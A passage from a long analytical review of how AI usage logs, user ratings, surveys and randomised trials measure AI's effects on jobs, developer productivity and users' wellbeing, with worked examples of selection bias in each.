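|---|---|---|---|
| Employment after 2022, Claude-based score | −0.14 points | −0.01 points | 93% |
| Employment after 2022, Copilot score | −0.19 points | −0.11 points | 42% |
| Projected job growth 2024–34, Claude-based score | −0.70 points | −0.38 points | 45% |

The ranking of occupations also changed. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries were among the most exposed under the original Claude-based score, but customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced them after the weights changed.

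Yin and Ogut treat each pair of estimates as the two ends of a range that contains the true effect. This works only if selection of tasks within occupations biases the estimate in the same direction as selection between occupations. They can't check that, because no representative data show how workers divide their time among these tasks. If accountants use Claude more than other workers do, but mainly for the tasks it handles worst, the true effect could lie outside the range.

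Tasks and users are also less cleanly separated in the logs than in the formula. Anthropic assigns each conversation to an occupation by its content, without knowing the user's job, so a manager who writes a script counts towards computing. In the survey for Anthropic's June Economic Index, managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. An occupation's ψ therefore reflects both what people do with Claude and who they are, and changing the weights removes some of each influence.

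The regressions also don't isolate AI's effect on jobs, because for six of the ten scores, employment in more and less exposed occupations was already moving differently before 2022. Yin and Ogut's argument doesn't depend on a causal reading, though. Their main result is that switching to a newer release of the same company's log can nearly double a researcher's estimate, and a researcher who used only one release wouldn't know this.

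### Public chat datasets and outside researchers

Most researchers can't use company logs because the companies keep them private. Many use WildChat instead, including to forecast how new models will behave. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot's log and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot's log, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively. Later months of WildChat also contain many near-identical prompts, apparently from people running automated jobs through the free service.

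*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which outside teams tested their questions on WildChat before using them to study Claude's private logs. WildChat leaned more towards casual and creative use than Claude's traffic did, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude. WildChat's users are more technical than the average person who opened Copilot in Bing but less work-oriented than Claude's users, so no single correction would make WildChat representative of chatbot users in general.

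The pilot involved METR, a Stanford lab and an Oxford lab. Each team wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received categories and counts but never saw a conversation. Anthropic could review their work for user privacy, confidential information, material that might help people break its rules, and accuracy. The teams were otherwise free to publish unwelcome results, and Anthropic has released the data they received.

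This lets outsiders help choose the research questions, which matters because companies tend to study what interests them. The Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves.

But the teams' data still had most of the log's selection bias and some of its labeling problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the samples contained no API traffic and no conversations from Team or Enterprise plans, which left out much business use. The Claude Code sample covered only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic also removed or edited categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These categories accounted for 3 to 4% of the conversations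 it reviewed in each study, a loss that is serious mainly for research on misuse.

Labels for questions about harm need particular care. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and give Claude no way to answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. Claude also tends to describe minor problems in strong terms, and may label a correct answer "overconfidence" for lacking a caveat. Anthropic therefore advises against using the resulting categories to estimate how common a harm is. It withheld one whole question from the Oxford team because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories, which someone with access to the transcripts could have checked.

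The three teams also could not have studied survivorship, because each study drew a fresh random sample of conversations. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy protections before supporting research that follows users over time.

### What ratings show about unrated replies

Some products ask users to rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings have an advantage over grades from a model because they come from the person who wanted the answer, but few users give them, and those who do are often annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a product where 34% of ratings were positive, but the corrected estimate was that 83% of replies were satisfactory.

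Let q be the share of replies that satisfy the user, a the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If every rating is honest, the share of ratings that are positive is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

This equals q only when a and b are the same. When 34% of ratings are positive, the true share of satisfactory replies depends entirely on the ratio of b to a:

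| How many times likelier dissatisfied users are to rate | Satisfactory replies, if 34% of ratings are positive |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 34% |
| 2.5 | 56% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 9.5 | 83% |

The 83% comes from an earlier publication by the same researchers. Its main method corrects for a different problem, which is that people rate some topics more often than others. The method groups conversations into topics by text similarity, estimates the share of positive ratings in each topic, and averages these shares, weighting each topic by its share of all traffic. For topics with very few ratings, the estimate also uses ratings from other topics. This works if people are equally likely to rate good and bad replies within a topic. If unhappy users rate more often whatever the topic, the method doesn't remove the resulting error.

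In the newer work, Morandi and Viswanathan allow satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic to differ in how often they leave ratings. Each topic then has three unknowns, q, a and b, but only two useful counts, the number of ratings and the number that are positive, so many combinations of q, a and b fit the counts equally well. To choose among these combinations, they assume that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with some room for variation around both figures.

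They tested the methods on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored models' replies. They counted replies that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good, which was 62.5% of them. They then hid the scores and simulated ratings from users who were more likely to rate bad replies than good ones. Only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. The core method from the earlier publication estimated that 36% of replies were good, and other versions without the added assumptions were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. The version with those assumptions estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 simulations, that version's interval always contained the true figure and the earlier method's interval never did.

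The successful version's assumptions were close to the typical values in the simulation. Satisfied users' chance of rating ranged evenly from 2% to 12% across topics, averaging the 7% that the method assumes. Dissatisfied users were between 1 and 10 times as likely to rate, with a typical ratio of about 3, close to the assumed 2.5. When Morandi and Viswanathan simulated users who were equally likely to rate good and bad replies, the method was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the uncorrected average.

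A company can't work out the two assumed figures, a and b, from its feedback dashboard alone, despite the claim that any company can. The dashboard shows the share of conversations that end in a thumbs-up, qa, and the share that end in a thumbs-down, (1 − q)b. Working out a or b from these shares requires q, the quantity the company is trying to find. The assumptions have to come from somewhere else, such as a survey of users who left no rating.

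The 83% is therefore best read as a model's estimate. In the simulation, the earlier method's estimates were too low, so the true figure for that product could be even higher, but Morandi and Viswanathan leave it to future work to confirm this on a real product with labeled conversations. A company could get a more reliable estimate by grading 400 conversations drawn at random, whether or not users rated them. The sampling error would be about 5 percentage points either way, and any grading errors would be additional.

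Some studies combine ratings with automatic grades. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft Copilot, uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and a model that grades whether each task was completed. The model covers conversations that nobody rated, but its grades can still depend on users' willingness to comment if they are based partly on users' reactions in the text. In Anthropic's Claude Code study, evidence of verified success could include passing tests or an explicit confirmation from the user. Among sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may simply be more likely to say that they got what they asked for.

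### Surveys beside logs

Surveys can reach people who never appear in a log. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers about which parts of their jobs they use AI for. Workers in many occupations used AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half had adopted it. A chatbot's logs could therefore contain many conversations with accountants even if most accountants never use it.

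The survey also shows AI use spread more evenly across tasks. Yin and Ogut report that the most common 5% of tasks account for 57% of use in chat logs but only 19% in the survey. Bick and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the way companies classify chats, which favours generic activities found in many occupations. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats are classified as editing written materials, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. A nurse who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a discharge letter may be counted under editing in the log, but would probably describe the work in a survey as part of nursing. Survey answers are imperfect too, because they depend on memory, but they do show that some of the apparent concentration of AI use comes from the way chats are labelled.

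Switching from logs to a survey can reverse a result. Yin and Ogut found that an occupation one standard deviation higher on the Claude-based score had projected job growth 0.70 points lower over the decade. When they used workers' own reports of AI use instead, an occupation one standard deviation higher had projected growth 1.67 points higher. Using AI at work is different from having tasks that AI could do, so the two estimates need not agree. But if either were described as the effect of "AI exposure", a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

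Anthropic's June survey linked people's answers to their own use of Claude. Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. It compared their answers with what it calls observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that it already sees people doing with Claude. Users in occupations with higher observed exposure also reported higher shares, but the reported shares were systematically higher than the observed ones.

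Anthropic offers two plausible reasons. Few people do every task officially listed for their occupation, and the survey mostly reached people who use AI more than others. The wording of the question is a third. Respondents estimated what AI could do, while the log records what people have used Claude for, and many people have tasks that they think AI could handle but haven't given to it. Respondents may also have had other companies' products in mind. Anthropic treats an answer about capability as an answer about use when it concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for".

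Respondents could also be wrong about what AI can do. People who delegated whole tasks to Claude more often gave higher estimates, either because they had seen it succeed or because confident people delegate more. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 points lower than people in their first year of work. The experienced respondents may know difficulties that beginners overlook, or do harder work under the same job title. Anthropic could learn more by asking respondents to name specific tasks and then having Claude attempt them.

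The sample also limits the result. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the few weeks it studied, because so few sessions give an unreliable picture of a person's habits. This cutoff is reasonable for measuring how people use Claude, but it removes most people who tried Claude on their work and decided it couldn't do the job.

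## Developer productivity measured by trial and by transcript

A deployment log shows what people did with AI, but not how long the same work would have taken them without it. That comparison is needed to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person achieves. METR has tried to measure uplift for software developers both by running trials that randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task, and by having a model estimate from transcripts how long logged work would have taken by hand. METR's second trial found that AI cut working time by 4 to 18%, while the transcript study suggested that some people worked up to 13 times as fast. Part of this gap probably arises because developers keep the tasks that suit AI best out of trials but still use AI for them, so those tasks appear in the logs.

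### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. METR recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers recorded their own working time and earned $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

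Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The models they used are now long out of date, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. Their mistaken beliefs matter more, because much of the later evidence depends on people's estimates of how much time AI saves them.

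Earlier trials often counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). AI can raise these counts without helping developers get more done, for example by making code longer. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the list of tasks before random assignment and measuring how long each task took.

The coin flip makes the AI and no-AI tasks comparable, but it doesn't make them representative of a developer's work, because developers have already chosen which tasks to submit. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects, on which AI might have helped more. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to tasks that developers were willing to do without AI, and AI may have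 done better on the rest of their work.

Developers can also bias a trial by abandoning tasks after they are randomly assigned. This is more serious, because the remaining AI and no-AI tasks may no longer be comparable even with each other. According to a summary quoted in *Where's Your Ed At?*, METR found no sign of this in 2025, since developers did not drop hard no-AI tasks more often than others.

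### Why the follow-up was unreliable

METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. They again submitted tasks before random assignment determined whether they could use AI.

| | First trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
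|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when AI was allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The results suggest that AI had started to save developers time, but both of the new intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become less willing to work without AI. During 2025, many of them adopted agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

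More developers than before declined to take part, because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. In surveys, 30 to 50% of developers said they were withholding some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. When a developer withholds such a task, the comparison remains fair for the remaining tasks, but the trial loses a case where AI could have saved 18 hours.

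Some developers also left no-AI tasks unfinished, and one finished none of them. This can badly distort the measured effect of AI, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a developer has ten easy tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two hard ones that take ten hours without AI and four with it. Coin flips assign five easy tasks and one hard task to each condition. If the developer finishes everything, the average is 3 hours 20 minutes without AI and 2 hours 20 minutes with it, a saving of 30%. If the developer abandons the hard no-AI task and the researchers average only finished tasks, the no-AI average falls to two hours, and AI appears to slow the developer down by 17%.

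METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do slow work without AI. METR believes rising expectations of AI mattered more, which fits what developers said. But pay and expectations changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The time records were less reliable too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Counting the whole wait as working time would make AI look slower than it was, while leaving out the time they spent checking on the agent would make it look faster.

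METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. That is reasonable if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, but the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested this using predictions developers made before the coin flip. AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks developers had expected it to speed up substantially. Their predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, which supports METR's view of the direction of the bias. They don't show its size, because nobody recorded how many tasks developers withheld or how much time AI saved on them.

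### Estimating time saved from transcripts

In February 2026, METR tried a cheaper method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. OpenAI's GPT-4o first summarised the agent's actions but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. METR instructed it to ignore failed work, abandoned work and effort spent setting up the agents.

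METR divided this estimate by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for day-to-day variation. The best estimate was 2.1 for the person who saved the least time and 11.6 for the person who saved the most. That person used Claude Code for more than 11 hours on an average active day and ran more than two main agents at once on average. METR suggests that its 2025 trial may have missed some of the benefit of running agents in parallel, because developers worked on one task at a time.

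GPT-5's estimates are the weakest part of the method. METR checked them against only 34 human estimates. On average they were within a factor of two or three of the human figures, and most were higher. If GPT-5's estimates were twice the true time for everyone, a ratio of 11.6 would still mean a large saving, but a ratio of 2.1 would mean almost none. The human figures were also estimates, since nobody repeated the work without AI. In the 2025 trial, developers had misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

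Even with perfect time estimates, these ratios would not measure productivity. The transcripts leave out work that people did without Claude Code, and people mostly use it where they expect it to help. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings at the usual speed. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times.

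### When AI changes which tasks people do

The transcripts also include work that people would not have done without AI. When a task becomes easier, people do more of it, which economists call task substitution. For one staff member, METR estimated that 3.5 of eight pull requests were work of this kind. They accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick. The time saved on such a task greatly overstates the value it adds. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the example of one of its authors, who started building personal apps once Claude could make a working one in a single attempt. Building an app now took him minutes instead of months, but he had not thought it worth the effort before, so it was probably not worth months of work to him.

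METR (2026) illustrates the effect with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour, with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Before AI, the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day. With AI, the engineer produces four of each. There are several ways to describe the gain:

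| What is compared | Gain |
|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work, without and with AI | 1.67 times |
| Value of a day's work, before and after AI | 2.24 times |
| Time for the new day's work, without and with AI | 3 times |
| Time for the new pull requests alone, without and with AI | 5 times |

The estimated gain in value depends on METR's assumption about how documents and pull requests combine to produce value. Even if every recorded time were exact, a log of only the AI-assisted work would show the fivefold gain, which is more than twice the gain in value.

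This is why METR treats its transcript ratios as a soft upper bound on uplift. The bound is soft because people could save more time on work the transcripts don't cover, such as questions they ask in a chat window, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people. The formal argument also assumes that people spend their time well, but they may not, for instance if they do coding that is enjoyable but not useful.

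Workers also report larger gains in speed than in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimates were that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. These figures may be too high, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

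### The same 100 tasks in a trial and in a log

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts that time by 5% for 70 of them and by 60% for the other 30. The true saving across all 100 is 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 60%, or 21.5%. If the developer withholds the 30 from a trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the trial finds a saving of 5%. If the developer uses AI only for those 30, the log shows a saving of 60%.

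| Tasks included | Time saved |
|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 21.5% |
| Trial with the 70 only | 5% |
| Trial with the 70 and half of the 30 | 14.7% |
| Log with the 30 only | 60% |
| Log with the 30 and 20 of the 70 | 38% |

Every figure is correct for the tasks it covers. The trial and log figures differ because the developer prefers to use AI on the 30 tasks, which keeps those tasks out of the trial and puts them in the log. As AI improves on those tasks, the developer has more reason to withhold them from the trial, so the trial's estimate could stay at 5% while the true saving rises.

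The correct average gives the trial's result of 5% a weight of 70% and the log's result of 60% a weight of 30%, which comes to 21.5%. The midpoint of the two results is 32.5%, which is 11 percentage points too high. Neither source contains the weights, but a researcher could estimate them by asking developers to keep a diary of all their tasks, including the ones they withhold from the trial or do without AI.

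The example doesn't show how much of METR's gap comes from selection. An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast, well below 2.1, the lowest of the best estimates from the transcripts. But the two studies covered different people and projects, and task substitution and GPT-5's long estimates would both raise the transcript ratios. The ranges also overlap slightly, since the interval for returning developers extends to a 38% cut in time, or 1.6 times as fast, and the transcript range starts at about 1.5.

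### Redesigning the trials

METR proposed, among other changes, giving developers fixed tasks to do with or without AI. This would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the result would depend on which tasks METR chose. If METR took equal numbers from the two groups in the example above, it would find a saving of 32.5%. Fixed tasks can also be unrealistic. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI made developers 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a task that probably resembles a lot of the model's training data. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more done in their own work.

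Fixed tasks also don't solve the recruitment problem, because some participants must still work without AI. To avoid this, *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes having people do fixed tasks only with AI and comparing their times with estimates of how long the tasks take by hand. Testing a new model this way would be affordable, at roughly $10,000 for 50 tasks of about an hour each, but the results would depend on the same kind of estimate that weakens the transcript study. The estimates would be more convincing if people had timed the tasks before they had AI.

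A trial can instead randomise developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then know in advance whether they could use AI on a task. But those who rely most on AI would have even more reason to refuse to take part, since they might lose it for the whole study. METR also notes that this design is less able to detect an effect. A trial like its follow-up would have 57 randomised units instead of more than 800. Very large trials can make up for this. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an earlier trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. That trial found an average productivity gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers.

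A trial can randomise who is offered access to AI instead of banning some participants from using it. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports such a trial among researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Those given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short for new projects to become papers.

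This design also introduces selection bias because it excludes people who had already adopted agents. Anthropic followed about 250 of these people separately and found that they produced more research than nonadopters. That comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the agents, since more productive researchers may also adopt new tools sooner.

The control group in Anthropic's trial could also use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given free access. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering free access rather than the effect of using AI. Experts interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describe this as a general difficulty, because as AI becomes part of everyday tools, it gets harder to define a control group and to keep its members from using AI.

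Shorter trials with higher pay are the most direct response to the follow-up's problems. A developer who wouldn't give up AI for months might do so for a few days, and closer supervision would leave fewer tasks unfinished. However, a short trial leaves out long projects, where agents may save the most time. It can also be expensive. One developer expected a task to take two hours with AI and twenty without. At $150 an hour, that task would cost $300 with AI and $3,000 without. METR expects such costs to grow as AI improves.

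### Later estimates

Researchers have also used records that include work done without AI, which the transcripts lack. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendars, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Some selection bias remains because firms choose when to adopt the tools, and a firm might do so just as it reorganises its engineering teams.

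Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead started from the code merged by Anthropic's contributors, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, research output would increase by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. Kwa's central estimate is a factor of about 2.5.

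The calculation is weak because it treats new code as equivalent to old code. In the 2025 trial, developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when AI was allowed, though with a wide margin of error. Adjusting for the extra lines and for AI's smaller effect on difficult code lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing more code of little value, which would lower the estimate further. Kwa thinks a gain of less than two times is unlikely, but others at METR disagree with the analysis.

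In November 2026, METR published an assessment of a broader question, how much AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The evidence included test results, staffing data, surveys and about 15 interviews, but no randomised comparison. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

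METR has since returned to randomisation. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

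This pilot avoids the two main problems with the follow-up because participants could not withhold tasks and nobody had to give up AI. But the 1.8 figure is the newer model's advantage over the older one, and the pilot did not measure how long the work would have taken without AI. The figure also comes from a single task whose result is easy to measure. METR could learn more by repeating the comparison on tasks drawn at random from researchers' own work lists, including tasks they would normally keep out of a trial.

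## Usage data and randomised trials on users' wellbeing

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a log study and a randomised trial on how using ChatGPT affects people's emotional wellbeing. Both found that the heaviest users showed more signs of depending on the chatbot emotionally and reported less contact with other people. This agreement is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the trial didn't randomise how much people used ChatGPT. People who were already lonely may have used it more.

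### ChatGPT's logs and the four-week trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes a log study that used automated classifiers to detect signs of loneliness, vulnerability and dependence in more than 3 million conversations. The study concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The signs were more common in power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the signs. Because a single day was enough to qualify, the power users could include people who talked to ChatGPT far more than usual on a bad day.

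OpenAI also invited both groups to take a short survey and linked the 4,076 responses to the respondents' accounts. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. The invitation appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so the survey missed people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices. Phang and colleagues also warn of selection bias because people chose whether to respond.

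For the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The outcomes included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. The table shows regression coefficients adjusted for each person's starting score. Positive numbers mean worse outcomes.

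| | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More daily time (not randomised) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The effects of voice and topic on loneliness are tiny, at most about a twentieth of the standard deviation among participants at the start.

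The voice estimates also lose some of the benefit of randomisation, because they compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so six minutes a day was typical for a voice user but a sign of unusual keenness in a text user. If keen users tend to become lonelier for other reasons, this comparison makes voice look better than it is. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they spent, would avoid the problem.

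In a separate sample of about 400,000 logged conversations, most of OpenAI's classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use voice or text, text conversations had the most emotional content overall. The pattern in the logs probably reflects who chooses to speak to a chatbot, and about what, more than any effect of voice itself. The two results aren't exactly comparable, since Fang and colleagues counted messages instead of conversations and gave the voice models special instructions.

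### Loneliness as a cause of heavy use

Participants in the trial chose how long to talk to the chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who talked longer were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial. Time with the chatbot may have replaced time with people, or people with nobody to talk to may have turned to the chatbot. Something else, such as losing a job, could also have caused both loneliness and long conversations.

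Reverse causation alone can produce a large gap in loneliness between heavy and light users. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely, and that 30% of lonely users but only 10% of the others use a chatbot heavily. Then 60 of the 140 heavy users (43%) are lonely, compared with 140 of the 860 light users (16%), although the chatbot has had no effect on anyone. Even if it then relieved the loneliness of 10 heavy users, 36% of heavy users would still be lonely, more than twice the rate among light users.

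Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the trial, which removes much of this problem if loneliness is stable. But this adjustment doesn't account for a participant who feels lonelier and talks to ChatGPT more because their relationship ended in the second week.

Longer studies face the same difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, twice. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with people. But losing touch with friends could lead someone both to feel worse and to keep talking to a companion. The researchers also changed how they measured companionship use. They first asked people for their main purpose in using the service and later had them rate several purposes, so some people could appear to have changed their habits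 when they hadn't.

The OpenAI and MIT trial also lacked a comparison group, because every participant used a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an AI programme designed to improve wellbeing, did have a control group. Loneliness fell over a semester in both groups, so only the extra fall among the programme's users is evidence that it helped.

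### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

A larger survey found almost no link between heavy use and wellbeing. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and sense of their own capability, then compared the answers with records of their use. On Claude.ai, none of the four measures was clearly related to minutes of use, active days, number of conversations or how long people had been users.

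This doesn't show that heavy use is harmless, since a favourable difference between heavy and light users can cancel out a harm from use. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the full report, gives an example from Claude Code, where heavier users were slightly more satisfied with their lives. People with higher incomes may be both better able to afford heavy use and more satisfied. If the same were true on Claude.ai, it could hide a small negative effect of use.

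Anthropic also did not find significantly lower wellbeing among the heaviest 5% or 1% of users, but these groups were small. The top 1% was about 22 of 2,192 people, so their average had a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations. The survey could therefore have missed moderate harm among the people most likely to be harmed.

People's approach to AI was more closely related to their wellbeing. Anthropic asked whether they used AI deliberately and felt in control of how much they used it, and combined the answers into an "intentionality" score. The score correlated with self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). The correlations with capability and life satisfaction shrank after Anthropic adjusted for some people's tendency to give high ratings to everything.

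The link between using AI deliberately and being happier may not be causal. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may open a chatbot by reflex. The measures also overlap, since someone who feels in control of life in general will probably report feeling in control of their AI use too.

The September survey found one significant decline, in average self-rated capability, which fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale and by 0.27 points among 18- to 24-year-olds. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall, and many young people start a course or a job in September. Without a comparison group of people who don't use Claude, Anthropic couldn't tell whether AI was responsible. The survey also did not test people's skills.

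Only 28% of the original respondents to Anthropic's survey took part again, and those who had stopped using Claude may have been the least likely to reply. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated clinical scales, a choice that the public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem criticised. Faisal also cites a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to experience moderate depression. That result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic mainly compared Claude users with one another. Both studies are observational, and depressed people may turn to AI more often.

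### Trials that add a chatbot or take AI away

Researchers need to vary AI use at random to find out how it affects people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* with 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

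Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19), and those participants also met more people in person. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without ChatGPT they had asked family, friends or colleagues for help, which suggests that even a chatbot used for recipes and work questions can replace some human contact.

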